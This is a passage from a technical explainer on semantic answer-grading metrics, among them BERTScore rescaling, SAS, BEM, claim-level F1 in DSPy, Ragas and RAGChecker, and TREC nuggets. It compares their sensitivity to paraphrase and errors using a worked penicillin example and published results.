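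$$\hat F = \frac{F - b}{1 - b},$$

which is about 0 for an unrelated pair and 1 for a perfect match.

In the paper's translation tests, a German-to-English system had a raw F1 of 0.943 and a rescaled F1 of 0.664, while an English-to-German system had 0.867 and 0.656. Solving the formula for $b$ gives baselines of about 0.83 and 0.61. Most of the gap between the raw scores therefore comes from the different networks that computed them, so it isn't good evidence that the first system is much better.

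Rescaling makes scores easier to read without making them more accurate. Because the formula is linear, it cannot change the order of two answers, or of two models, graded with the same network. With a baseline of 0.83, the toy answer "found 1928" would move from 0.925 to 0.56, and "discovered 1938" from 0.96 to 0.76. The wrong answer still scores higher, and its lead looks more convincing because it has grown from 0.035 to 0.20.

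Bad answers will also probably score above the baseline. It comes from random web sentences, which share neither topic nor style, whereas a wrong answer to a question about penicillin will probably mention penicillin. A more suitable comparison is the random-pair floor, the average score when answers are paired with reference answers to other questions in the same benchmark, though even these pairs are less alike than a wrong answer and its own reference.

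### The narrow band in practice

*Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026), a study of Greek school exams, shows how little of the range remains for telling models apart. It introduces two benchmarks, Prot-Ex, from entrance exams for selective state schools, and Pan-Ex, from the national university entrance exams. It grades open-ended answers from four models with BERTScore and with an LLM judge, Gemma 3 27B, which follows separate grading rules for each subject. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

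| Model | Prot-Ex, BERTScore | Prot-Ex, judge | Pan-Ex, BERTScore | Pan-Ex, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.11 | 45.48 | 65.68 | 30.81 |
| KriKri 8B (adapted to Greek) | 68.31 | 69.93 | 64.77 | 59.33 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 69.36 | 83.46 | 66.88 | 74.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.29 | 84.21 | 63.86 | 75.49 |

All eight BERTScore averages lie between 64 and 71, while the judge's range from 31 to 84. On Prot-Ex, both graders rank the models in the same order. On Pan-Ex, Qwen3 ranks last and Llama second by BERTScore, but Qwen3 ranks first and Llama last by the judge's scores. The contrast is greatest in Pan-Ex mathematics, where Qwen3 leads Llama by 74 points on the judge's scores (93.42 against 19.47) and by 4 points on BERTScore (73.88 against 69.94).

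Kyriazi and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes gave a quarter of the marks to a wrong answer, apparently for effort. The judge also belongs to the same model family as one of the models under test. But such leniency would narrow the judge's range of scores, so it can't explain why that range is so much wider than BERTScore's. The paper also gives an example that doesn't depend on the judge. A completely wrong answer to a Prot-Ex mathematics question had a BERTScore of 0.70, slightly above the average for three of the four models on that benchmark.

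This kind of grader is particularly badly suited to mathematics. A wrong solution uses the same terms, symbols and connecting phrases as a correct one, so nearly every token has a close match, and the few numbers that determine whether the answer is right are a small share of the average. The paper attributes the problem partly to reliance on word overlap, and describes BERTScore as a traditional lexical metric. This is only partly right, because embeddings do give credit for paraphrases. They fail here because texts about the same problem resemble each other whether or not the reasoning is correct.

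F1 scores still fall in a narrow band when the embeddings come from a model trained on specialist text. *CODA*, the clinical reasoning paper, computes F1 with BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical text and should recognise medical synonyms better than BERT. Eight general-purpose models, including GPT 5.4 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, averaged between 65.9 and 75.0 on its open questions. On one task, about obesity risk, their F1 was between 64.8 and 72.2, although their BLEU-1, which measures the share of an answer's words that also occur in the reference, never exceeded 10. Some of that gap must be credit for paraphrase, and some is the similarity that embeddings assign even to unrelated texts. Without scores for mismatched pairs, we can't tell how large each part is.

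### Network, layer and settings

"BERTScore" is therefore the name of a family of scores, which vary with choices such as the network and the layer. The network processes a text in successive layers (12 or 24, for example), and each layer has its own embedding for every token. Zhang and colleagues tried the layers of twelve networks and kept, for each network, the layer whose scores correlated best with human ratings of translations from 2016. This was usually a middle or later-middle layer, and the last layers did markedly worse.

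| Network | Layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 12 | 9 |
| BERT large | 24 | 18 |
| RoBERTa large | 24 | 17 |
| RoBERTa large, further trained on inference | 24 | 19 |
| XLNet large | 24 | 7 |

BERTScore needs no human grades to run, but its layer was chosen using human judgements of translated sentences, and that layer may not be the best one for exam answers. In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) compared SQuAD answers that share no words and got a correlation with human labels of 0.27 from plain BERT and 0.52 from a network trained to compare sentences. They took plain BERT's embeddings from its second layer, whereas Zhang and colleagues recommend the ninth, so the choice of layer may explain part of the gap.

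The choice of network seems to matter more than how tokens are matched. Letting several tokens share a partner is simpler than the matching in MoverScore, a rival score that finds the smallest total change needed to turn all the words of one text into those of the other. When Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same network and settings, MoverScore's matching brought no consistent improvement. A larger gain came from further training the network on natural language inference, a task in which it learns whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This makes sense, because that training rewards a network for distinguishing "rose" from "fell".

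The settings are also where attempts to repeat published results go wrong. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, reran the experiments behind four scores of this family. BERTScore did best. Its average correlation with human ratings of translations came out at 0.354, against a published 0.353, and they credit its makers with publishing a string that records the exact settings. The other three caused more trouble:

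- For MoverScore, some results depended on a change in text preparation that neither the paper nor the code mentioned. Chen and colleagues learned of it only from the researchers themselves.
- For BaryScore, they could not confirm that it beat its rivals on every language pair, because MoverScore did much better in their runs than the BaryScore paper had reported.
- For SentSim, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference, the code had read the wrong column of a data file. It compared the scores with another model's probabilities instead of human ratings. After the correction, the average correlation of one version fell from 0.498 to 0.454, below an older method that it had seemed to beat.

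Chen and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. Switching off idf weights usually changed MoverScore's correlation with human ratings by less than 5%, but by more than 35% on one set of German-to-English translations. BERTScore was less sensitive to idf weights, but it was more sensitive than the simplest version of MoverScore to the removal of common words in English and Chinese. Languages with many word endings, such as Turkish and Russian, were often outliers, so settings that work for English can be a poor choice for other languages.

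A settings string is useful even to readers who don't plan to rerun the evaluation. In the *BERTScore* paper's table of translation systems, the text lists BERT base as the network for German-to-English, but the settings string lists layer 17 of RoBERTa large. The string must be right, since a baseline of 0.83 fits RoBERTa large. The main text of the Greek study doesn't give the network or layer, so readers can't tell what baseline applies to its scores or compare them with BERTScores from other papers.

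BERTScore runs fast enough to be practical. On a graphics card from 2017, it took 15.6 seconds to score 2,998 translations, compared with 5.4 seconds for a standard word-matching score.

### SEM-F1, which matches sentences

SEM-F1, which Bansal and colleagues built for news summaries, applies the same best-partner formula to sentences instead of tokens, with one embedding per sentence.

When there are several references, SEM-F1 joins them into one text to compute precision, so a sentence in the answer earns credit if any reference contains its content. It computes recall against each reference separately and averages the results. The SQuAD script instead keeps the best score across references. SEM-F1's method suits references that each cover part of the truth, but it penalises an answer that fully matches one of several alternative references.

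SEM-F1 uses the raw similarities and no thresholds, although the paper's presentation suggests otherwise. The researchers needed thresholds to compare SEM-F1 with people, who had labelled each sentence as present, partly present or absent in the other text. With thresholds of 0.45 and 0.75, for example, a similarity below 0.45 counts as absent, one of at least 0.75 as present, and anything between as partly present. The researchers tried seven pairs of thresholds with three embedding models and describe the results as stable, which is true for two of the models. For the third, agreement with the human labels on recall fell from 0.76 to 0.61 when the thresholds rose from 0.35 and 0.65 to 0.60 and 0.80. The agreement measure gives 1 for the same label and 0.5 for confusing "present" with "partly present".

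The paper also scored randomly mismatched pairs, which makes its scores easier to interpret than most. Summaries paired with references for other news events averaged 0.16 to 0.22, depending on the embedding model, while correct pairs averaged 0.61 to 0.63. The scores for mismatched pairs are far below BERTScore's baselines, probably in part because two of the three embedding models were trained specifically to tell similar sentences from dissimilar ones, whereas BERT was trained to guess hidden words.

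SEM-F1 needs texts of several sentences. If the answer and the reference are one sentence each, there is only one pair to compare, and precision, recall and F1 all equal that pair's cosine similarity. The score then cannot distinguish an answer that adds something from one that leaves something out. All four penicillin answers are single sentences, so SEM-F1 just compares two embeddings for each.

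### Scores for the whole answer

Several graders make such a single comparison by design. They skip precision and recall and return one number for the whole answer. They differ in their inputs and training data.

| Grader | Input | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | answer and reference, read separately | paraphrases, then sentence pairs with human similarity ratings | cosine similarity of the two embeddings |
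| SAS | answer and reference, read together | sentence pairs with human similarity ratings | similarity score |
| BEM | passage, question, reference and answer | human verdicts on SQuAD answers | score for equivalence to the reference |
| PEDANTS | question, reference and answer | examples that follow rules from trivia contests | probability that the answer is correct |

The simplest design is the bi-encoder, which turns each text into one embedding separately and scores the pair by the cosine between their embeddings. A benchmark can compute each reference's embedding once and reuse it for every model, which can almost halve the running time. But because the network compresses each text without access to the other, the embedding may retain little information about a detail that matters to the comparison, such as the year.

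Risch and colleagues avoid this with a cross-encoder called semantic answer similarity (SAS). The network processes both answers together as one text, with a marker between them. It can therefore compare "1928" directly with "1938" before it produces a score, but it must run again for every pair. The English version is a RoBERTa large network trained on the STS benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning. Because no German cross-encoder existed, they trained one on a machine translation of the same data.

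The main example in the semantic answer similarity (SAS) paper is a question about the number of plant species in the Amazon region. The reference answer is "40,000" and the model's answer is "tens of thousands". Exact match and token F1 give 0, SAS gives 0.55, and the human label corresponds to 0.50. SAS also had the highest correlation with human labels in most of the paper's tests.

Neither SAS nor the bi-encoder takes the question as input, so they can't account for whether a difference between two answers matters to that question. Risch and colleagues had people label pairs of answers as dissimilar, approximately similar or equivalent, and their example of the middle class is "Joseph Priestley" and "Priestley". These answers are equally correct if the question is who discovered oxygen, but the missing first name would matter if the question asked for the full name.

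### Why equivalence depends on the question and has a direction

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* that a similarity score is the wrong kind of measure for this task, for two reasons.

Whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question and sometimes on the passage. "Secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" mean different things, but they are the same answer to "What types of teachers are retiring the most?" For a SQuAD question about who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future, the reference is "women". The answer "Queen Bees" is right only because the passage reports that Tesla used the phrase for women.

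The other reason is that equivalence is directional, so it matters whether the answer or the reference is more specific. Asked what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides many sunny days, a system answered "rain" where the reference was "infrequent rain". The answer is wrong because it omits "infrequent". For a question about why Warsaw has so many plant species, the reference is just "location", and the answer improves on it by explaining that the city lies where several large floral regions meet.

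No F1 score can capture this difference, because swapping the answer and the reference only swaps precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged. "Rain" against "infrequent rain" gets a token F1 of 0.67 whichever is the reference, and BERTScore F1 is also the same in either order. Giving recall more weight than precision, as $F_\beta$ allows, would break the symmetry, but it would treat all additions alike, whether helpful or misleading.

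Bulian and colleagues therefore define an answer as able to replace a reference, given the question and the passage, if it contains at least the same relevant information without adding misleading information or too much superfluous material. Human raters apply this definition by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. They first say whether the answer is completely different from the reference. If it isn't, they say whether it would give someone asking the question at least the same information, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. An answer that passes both checks counts as equivalent. For the others, raters also record whether the answer removed something important or added something bad.

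The training data came from SQuAD. The researchers split its training questions into five parts and trained five systems, each on four parts, then had each system answer the questions in the part it had not seen. Raters judged the answers that did not exactly match the reference, which produced 9,090 training examples. The test answers came from three other systems. The researchers collected 23,260 ratings in all. Where several people rated the same example, two randomly chosen ratings agreed 92% of the time, much better agreement than people reach when scoring summaries from 1 to 10. Across the whole set, raters considered 55% of the answers equivalent to the reference, although exact match had rejected all of them.

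BEM, short for BERT matching, is a BERT-base model trained on these verdicts. Given the passage, the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, it predicts whether a rater would call the two answers equivalent. Bulian and colleagues expect this to be easier than answering the question, since the correct answer is already in the input. BEM has a better training target than SAS, because its raters judged answers to questions rather than general sentence similarity.

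The target still has gaps. The definition assumes that both the answer and the reference come from the passage, and the systems that supplied the examples picked short spans from it. Neither condition holds for a chat model that answers from memory in three sentences. The definition counts only "excessive" superfluous information against an answer, so it would allow Answer D's extra details about Fleming. But the raters' main question asked whether the answer added *any* superfluous information, and a careful rater might have failed D for that. In practice, raters could be generous, accepting "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" as an answer to a question about a cause of immunodeficiency, although the reference was only "HIV/AIDS".

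PEDANTS, which Li, Mondal and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the neural network with logistic regression, a much smaller model that adds up weighted features of the question, the reference and the answer, mainly which words occur in them and how far the words overlap. PEDANTS adapts its criteria for a correct answer from the rules of trivia contests, which have long had to settle disputes about alternative names, missing details and inexact numbers, and the model is trained on examples of those criteria. It takes little compute to run, and its weights can be inspected. But a model that works from words has no general way to recognise a paraphrase it has not seen, which is the problem embeddings were supposed to solve.

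## F1 over ideas matched by a language model

To compute claim F1, a language model identifies the ideas or factual claims in the answer and in the reference, then judges which of them the other text also contains. Because the model checks for claims instead of measuring how similar words are, it can count a claim with the wrong year as unmatched. However, the model makes mistakes and can grade the same answer differently on two runs.

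### DSPy's SemanticF1

SemanticF1 in DSPy is the simplest of these scores, with only a few lines of source code. The language model reads the question, the reference and the answer, writes out its reasoning, and outputs precision and recall as fractions. Ordinary code then combines them into an F1.

The program never counts ideas, so a precision of 0.5 is only the model's estimate that the reference covers half of the answer. The model might as easily have output 0.6.

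The "decompositional" option, which is off by default, makes the model list the key ideas of each text before it reports the fractions. The list probably makes the estimate more stable, and it gives a person something to check. But with or without the list, the code uses only the two fractions, so a model that lists four ideas and matches two can still report 0.6 instead of 0.5.

During ordinary evaluation, SemanticF1 returns the F1 itself. During optimisation, DSPy searches for a better version of a program, for example one with a different prompt, and uses the score to choose between candidates. SemanticF1 then returns only whether the F1 reaches a threshold, 0.66 by default, because the search works better with a clear pass or fail. The threshold therefore never changes a reported benchmark average.

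The threshold is just below two thirds, an F1 that several quite different answers can have. For example, if a question asks who discovered penicillin and when, the answer "Alexander Fleming" contains half of the reference and nothing else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.67, so it passes without giving a date.

SemanticF1 compares the answer with one reference, whereas the SQuAD script takes the best score across several. SemanticF1 has no setting for the judge, so it runs on whichever model the user has configured, which may be the one that wrote the answers. If the grading call fails, DSPy records a 0 by default and continues, so a lost connection lowers the average as a wrong answer would.

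### Scores that count claims

In other tools, the model produces the claims and code does the counting. Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, a page in the documentation of a library for testing question-answering systems, describes one such score. A language model first breaks the answer and the reference into claims. It then checks each claim against the other text, and code computes precision, recall and F1 from the results. In its example, the answer is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris." and the reference adds that the tower is 1000ft high. The score is 0.67, for the same reason that "Alexander Fleming" gets 0.67 above.

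*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is a similar tool for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up passages and then writes an answer from them. One component extracts claims and another checks whether a text entails a given claim. Llama 3 70B did both jobs in the paper's experiments.

The two tools define precision in the same way but differ on recall. RAGChecker's recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer entails. Ragas divides the number of supported claims *in the answer* by that number plus the number of reference claims that the answer lacks. This combines claims from two lists, which may be split at different levels of detail. Suppose the reference has two claims and the answer covers only one of them, but the model splits the answer into three smaller claims. RAGChecker's recall is 1/2, and its F1 is 0.67. By the formula in its documentation,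 Ragas' recall is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.86, which is 0.19 higher because the model split the answer more finely.

### The penicillin answers

The reference "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928" contains two claims, that Fleming discovered penicillin and that the discovery happened in 1928. If the model splits the texts into claims and matches them correctly, the four answers score as follows.

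| Answer | Correct? | Matched claims in the answer | Covered claims in the reference | Claim F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reworded | Yes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |
| B, wrong date | No | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| C, negated | No | 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| D, longer, two extra claims | Yes | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| D, longer, three extra claims | Yes | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.57 |

Both correct answers now score higher than both wrong ones, which was not the case with token F1. The improvement over embeddings is clearest for B, because one wrong date halves its score but would hardly change an average over token similarities. Claim F1 also seems to spread models further apart. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) graded 15 models' summaries of EU laws against reference summaries in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. The best and worst models were 0.47 apart on Ragas' factual correctness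 and 0.12 apart on BERTScore.

Two of the scores in the table are uncertain. Ragas computes its score from only the answer and the reference, so its model has to infer what "It" refers to in A. C could also mean that Fleming discovered penicillin in some other year, and a judge that reads it this way may give credit for the name.

D's two rows differ only in how the model splits the same sentence. If it lists "Fleming was a Scottish bacteriologist" and "Fleming worked at St Mary's Hospital in London", D has two extra claims. If it separates "Scottish" from "bacteriologist", D has three, and a correct answer drops from just above the 0.66 threshold to well below it. If it also listed London separately, D would have four extra claims and score 0.5, the same as the answer with the wrong date.

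In general, if an answer covers all $k$ claims of the reference and adds $e$ others,

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{2k+e}.$$

Like token F1, this score penalizes length, but it counts claims instead of words. Wordiness doesn't lower the score, but every additional claim does. If the reference has 32 claims or fewer, a complete answer passes the 0.66 threshold only if its extra claims don't outnumber the claims in the reference.

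### Nuggets, the older version of the idea

People were scoring answers idea by idea long before language models could. The method comes from TREC, a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), tried it on 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" A human grader read all the systems' responses and wrote a list of "nuggets", which are facts that a response either contains or does not. The grader marked as vital those that any good definition must include, then ticked the nuggets in each response, whatever their wording.

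That gives recall, but precision also requires the total number of facts in a response, which graders in an earlier trial found too difficult to count. Voorhees gives the example of a phrase about an actor who "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake" of a film, and asks how many concepts it contains. She based precision on length instead. Each matched nugget adds 100 characters, not counting spaces, to a response's allowance. A response within its allowance has a precision of 1, and a longer one has a precision equal to the allowance divided by its length. Only vital nuggets count towards recall. The others only add to the allowance, so a short response neither gains nor loses by including them.

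The pilot weighted recall five times as heavily as precision. The version that Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, describes uses a weight of three:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}.$$

On the penicillin question, with who and when as the vital nuggets, this gives 1.0 to A, 0.53 to B and 0 to C. D has 104 characters and an allowance of 200, so it also gets 1.0, a better result than claim F1 gives it. The weakness is that short falsehoods don't lower the score. B scores the same as it would without a date, and D would still get 1.0 if it said Fleming was Italian.

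Writing the lists by hand is slow. For the 2024 TREC evaluation of RAG systems, NIST's graders needed about two and a half hours per question. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, handed the work to GPT-4o:

1. The model reads the relevant documents in turn and updates a list of at most 30 nuggets, each of 1 to 12 words.
2. It labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the 20 most important.
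3. It checks each answer against the list and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.

The main score is the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports. It has no precision term, but a 400-word limit on each answer restricts how much a system can gain by writing more.

GPT-4o wrote about 18 nuggets per question, compared with about 14 in lists that people had written or edited, and it called more of them vital. It was also stricter in matching. When people and GPT-4o checked the answers to 36 questions against the same lists, people found full support for 35.6% of the nuggets and GPT-4o for 27.2%, while GPT-4o chose "partly supported" almost three times as often.

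### True facts that the reference lacks

The quickest way to stop penalising D is to report recall alone, as the automated nugget score does. D then scores 1.0 however the model splits it into ideas. But an answer that adds three false claims to the two right ones also scores 1.0. Recall over words has the same weakness.

People mind padding only a little. In Brabant (2026), *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, two people rated answers to questions about a telecoms business from 1 to 5. A factual answer with the right amount of detail got 5, one with too much unimportant information got 4, and a factually incorrect answer got 2. On such a scale, D would lose at most one point and B would lose three. Their claim F1 scores differ by 0.17, or by 0.07 if D has three extra claims. RAGChecker's recall was among the metrics that best matched these ratings, which fits a scale that treats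 padding as a minor fault.

A better remedy is to keep recall against the reference but check the extra claims against another source. DSPy has a second function for this, CompleteAndGrounded. One model call estimates how much of the reference the answer covers, another estimates how much of the answer the retrieved passages support, and the score is the F1 of the two. If a passage mentions Fleming's profession and hospital, D gets 1.0.

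Ru and colleagues' results for their best system, which combined a neural retriever with GPT-4, suggest how much this matters. On average, 62.0% of the claims in its answers matched the reference. Another 28.9% did not match but came from a passage that contained at least one of the reference's claims, 3.5% came from other passages, and 5.7% had no support in any passage. Ru and colleagues count every unmatched claim as incorrect and treat the 28.9% as a sign that the system is sensitive to noise. But a claim about Fleming's hospital, taken from a passage about the discovery, would fall into the same group. Some of those claims are presumably true and even useful, so the 62.0% precision understates how accurate the answers were.

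This remedy needs passages, which a benchmark with only questions and references doesn't have. A passage can also support a false answer. If the retrieved page gives the year as 1938, answer B is fully supported and covers half of the reference, so CompleteAndGrounded gives it 0.67, which passes the default threshold.

Ru and colleagues also had GPT-4 expand the short references in six of their ten subject areas into long ones, which leaves fewer true facts unmatched. However, GPT-4 was one of the four models tested, and it had the highest F1 with both retrievers. It may well be the best of the four, but claim F1 rewards an answer for including the same details as the reference, and a model is likely to choose similar details when it writes both.

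### Uneven splitting

Ragas lets the user set how small the model makes the claims ("atomicity") and how much of the text they include ("coverage"). In one example from the documentation, a sentence calls Albert Einstein a German theoretical physicist and names two of his achievements. The model splits it into three claims at high atomicity and leaves it whole at low atomicity. In another, a sentence calls Charles Babbage a mathematician, philosopher, inventor and engineer. At low coverage, the model keeps only "mathematician" and "inventor", so "philosopher" and "engineer" don't affect the score, whether they are right or wrong.

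These settings reduce the variation but don't eliminate it. In the documentation's own examples, Einstein's nationality and profession form one claim, but Marie Curie's nationalities and professions are split into three.

Fine splitting penalizes extra facts more heavily, as in answer D, and coarse splitting can let errors through. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the checking model tended to accept a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. If the model keeps "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938" as a single claim, a lenient checker may accept it because the name is right, while a strict one will reject all of it. The best size for a claim therefore depends on the checker, as Tran and colleagues note, citing earlier work on fact-checking. They also cite a system whose splitter was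 trained to suit its checker, which improved a fact-checking score by up to 6.24 points. A user who switches to a new judge may have to choose the splitting settings again.

A simple solution for the reference is to split it into claims once, have a person correct the list, and use that list for every model. Otherwise the same reference may count as two claims when the program grades one model and as three when it grades another. Pradeep and colleagues provide some evidence that a corrected list helps. They compared how automatic and human scoring ranked the systems on each question. The average rank correlation was 0.49 when scoring was fully automatic, and 0.66 when people edited the lists and GPT-4o only did the matching. Editing took about an hour per question, but it only needs to be done once for a benchmark.

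A fixed list of ideas is enough to compute recall but not precision, because precision also requires splitting the model's answer into ideas, which can't be done before the answer is written. This problem led Voorhees to count characters instead, and a length allowance is still a reasonable choice where extra detail matters little.

### Important and trivial claims

Claim F1 counts every claim equally. This does little harm in a short answer like B, where the date is one of two claims. But current models often answer in paragraphs, and one wrong fact among twenty lowers precision by only five points, even if it is the one the question asked for.

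In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured this on 6,733 questions. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, and a language model then made two altered copies of the answer, one omitting the most important piece of information and one falsifying it. The researchers checked claims against source documents instead of a reference answer, but precision is calculated the same way. For questions with a single right answer, the paragraphs contained about 22 claims on average, of which only about four were vital. The table shows the average scores for these questions.

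| Score, in % | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall, vital nuggets only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

Falsifying the key fact lowered ordinary precision by six points and vital precision by 24. Removing it left both unchanged, as expected, but lowered vital recall by 25 points. An F1 over vital claims alone would therefore drop sharply after either error. It would also correct D's score to 1.0, because Fleming's hospital is not vital to the question.

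A check that flagged any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim caught 89.5% of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 45.0% of the originals. Some of the originals must contain real errors, since GPT-4o makes mistakes, but a check that flags almost half of the unaltered answers is too imprecise to use as a benchmark score.

Marking core ideas works less well when a question has no obvious core. For open-ended requests such as a short biography, the model labelled 11 of 29 claims vital, and falsifying one key fact lowered vital precision only from 82.7 to 75.4. For precision, a language model also has to label each new answer separately. For recall, the benchmark's makers can mark the core ideas in the reference themselves, once, while correcting the list.

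### Variation between runs and between judges

The best measurements of how much claim F1 varies come from Dalerci and colleagues, who used Ragas' factual correctness with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They set the temperature, which controls output randomness, to 0 and fixed the random seed, but the scores still varied because OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs with these settings.

They graded 200 sampled outputs ten times each. The 95% confidence interval for average factual correctness was only 0.009 wide, so the average over many answers is quite stable. Scores for single answers vary much more, with a standard deviation over the ten runs of between 0.043 and 0.054 across the benchmark's LLM-judged scores. If D's score varies by that much around 0.67, it will fall below the 0.66 threshold on nearly half of all runs, even without a systematic change in the judge's grading.

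Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as within one judge. When GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each graded the same 200 outputs, the standard deviation between judges ranged from 0.100 to 0.221. Dalerci and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and for which 0.67 is a common minimum. For factual correctness it was 0.68 on question answering and 0.55 on summaries, whose claims are harder to verify because a summary can represent its source in many ways. The judges also ranked the outputs differently, so they did not differ only in how generously they scored. None of the three favoured its own outputs, which is some reassurance for anyone who runs SemanticF1 with its default settings.

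Judges with broader tasks can be much less consistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how well LLM judges agree with themselves when they repeat a grading task three times. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, had an alpha of 0.56 and gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On SummaC, which tests whether a summary is consistent with its source, the same model's alpha was close to 0.8. Deciding whether a text contains a claim is more like the SummaC task, which is a good reason to split an answer into claims before judging it.

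Human graders don't always give the same answer the same score either. At TREC 2004, 13 pairs of submissions contained identical responses to the open-ended questions, and the same grader scored both copies. Voorhees reports that the average scores within a pair never differed by more than 0.012, although in one pair 12 of the 64 questions received different scores. Claim F1 varies by a similar amount from run to run, and the variation averages out in the same way.

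Averaging repeated gradings reduces the variation between runs of the same judge. Five runs would reduce a standard deviation of 0.05 to about 0.02, but Dalerci and colleagues decided against this because it would cost five times as much. Averaging doesn't remove differences between judges. Providers update their models, and a score from last year's judge may not be comparable with one from this year's, so a benchmark needs to use an exact version of the judge and report that version with the scores. When the provider withdraws that version, the only safe course is to regrade every model's stored answers with the new one.

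## How scores react to paraphrase and to changes of meaning

A semantic score should barely change when someone rewords a correct answer, and it should drop sharply when a small edit makes the answer wrong. The size of either change is hard to interpret without comparing it to the other.

A drop of 0.05 after a negation looks too small, but it would be ample if paraphrases cost only 0.01. Let $S(p)$ be the score of a correct paraphrase and $S(e)$ the score of an edited, wrong copy of the reference. The reference itself scores 1. The useful quantity is the loss from the error divided by the loss from the rewording:

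$$\rho = \frac{1 - S(e)}{1 - S(p)}.$$

The ratio $\rho$, which is the score lost to a change of meaning divided by the score lost to a paraphrase, should be well above 1. If it is below 1, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one. On the penicillin question, token F1 deducts 0.47 from the reworded answer A, 0.17 from B, which has the wrong date, and 0.29 from C, which is negated, so $\rho$ is 0.36 for the date and 0.61 for the negation. BERTScore's baseline rescaling doesn't change $\rho$ because it divides both losses by the same number.

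The result also depends on how far the paraphrase strays from the reference, so a test with mild rewordings makes every score look better than it is. Averages can hide failures on single items, so many studies report how often the correct text scores higher than the wrong one. Guessing between the two would be right 50% of the time.

### Rewording the answer and rewording the question

Rewording an answer tests the grader, because the correct grade stays the same. In a 2026 experiment, researchers instead reworded benchmark questions, which tests the model because it may answer differently. Nearly all of the 23 models scored lower when words in the questions were replaced with synonyms. Changes to sentence structure had mixed effects and sometimes raised scores. Both kinds of change affected how the models ranked on complex tasks.

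A penalty for wording can look like a failure to understand the question. If a question says "physician" where the passage says "doctor", a model may repeat "physician" in a correct answer and lose marks under exact match.

### Spelling, dates and times

The mildest rewording changes only a spelling or the format of a date or time. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) made such changes to answers that agreed with a reference, then graded both versions against the same references.

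For DROP, the benchmark of counting and sorting questions, they kept 12 pairs from 11 questions in which the original answer scored 100 on both exact match and token F1. The rewritten versions scored 33.3 on exact match and 77.2 on token F1. With only 12 pairs, each one changes the exact match score by 8.3 points. The 95% interval for the loss is 36.4 to 92.3 points on exact match and 5.2 to 41.6 on token F1, so the experiment shows a loss on both metrics but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

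Six of the pairs differed in spelling and six in the order of a written date. Token F1 ignores word order, so "21 April 2025" got full marks against "April 21, 2025". All of the F1 loss came from the spelling pairs, which lost 45.7 points on average, about what a two-word answer loses when one of its words is spelled differently.

The experiment doesn't show how often models write such variants. A model that writes British English would probably lose these marks more often than one that writes American English, since American forms made up between 62.4% and 94.4% of the spelling, date, time and unit conventions that Nayeem and Rafiei detected in 11 text benchmarks. A list of spelling variants and a single date format would remove most of the problem with little effort.

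They also tested TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It supplies correct and incorrect references, and an answer passes if it is more similar to its closest correct reference than to its closest incorrect one. The 33 pairs came from 25 questions, and 28 of them differed in spelling. Similarity to the closest correct reference fell from 100 to 88.9 under ROUGE-1, a word-overlap F1 much like token F1, and from 97.0 to 69.2 under BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, but the pass rate stayed at 97.0% under both. Verdicts changed only under ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. Its pass rate fell from 100% to 93.9%, a difference of two answers.

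The verdicts stay the same because rewording lowers an answer's similarity to both correct and incorrect references. The rule can also correct token F1's verdict on the penicillin question if the benchmark adds the incorrect reference "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938".

| Answer | Correct? | Token F1 with the correct reference | Token F1 with the incorrect reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
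| A, reworded | Yes | 0.53 | 0.40 | pass |
| B, wrong date | No | 0.83 | 1.00 | fail |
| C, negated | No | 0.71 | 0.57 | pass |
| D, longer | Yes | 0.52 | 0.43 | pass |

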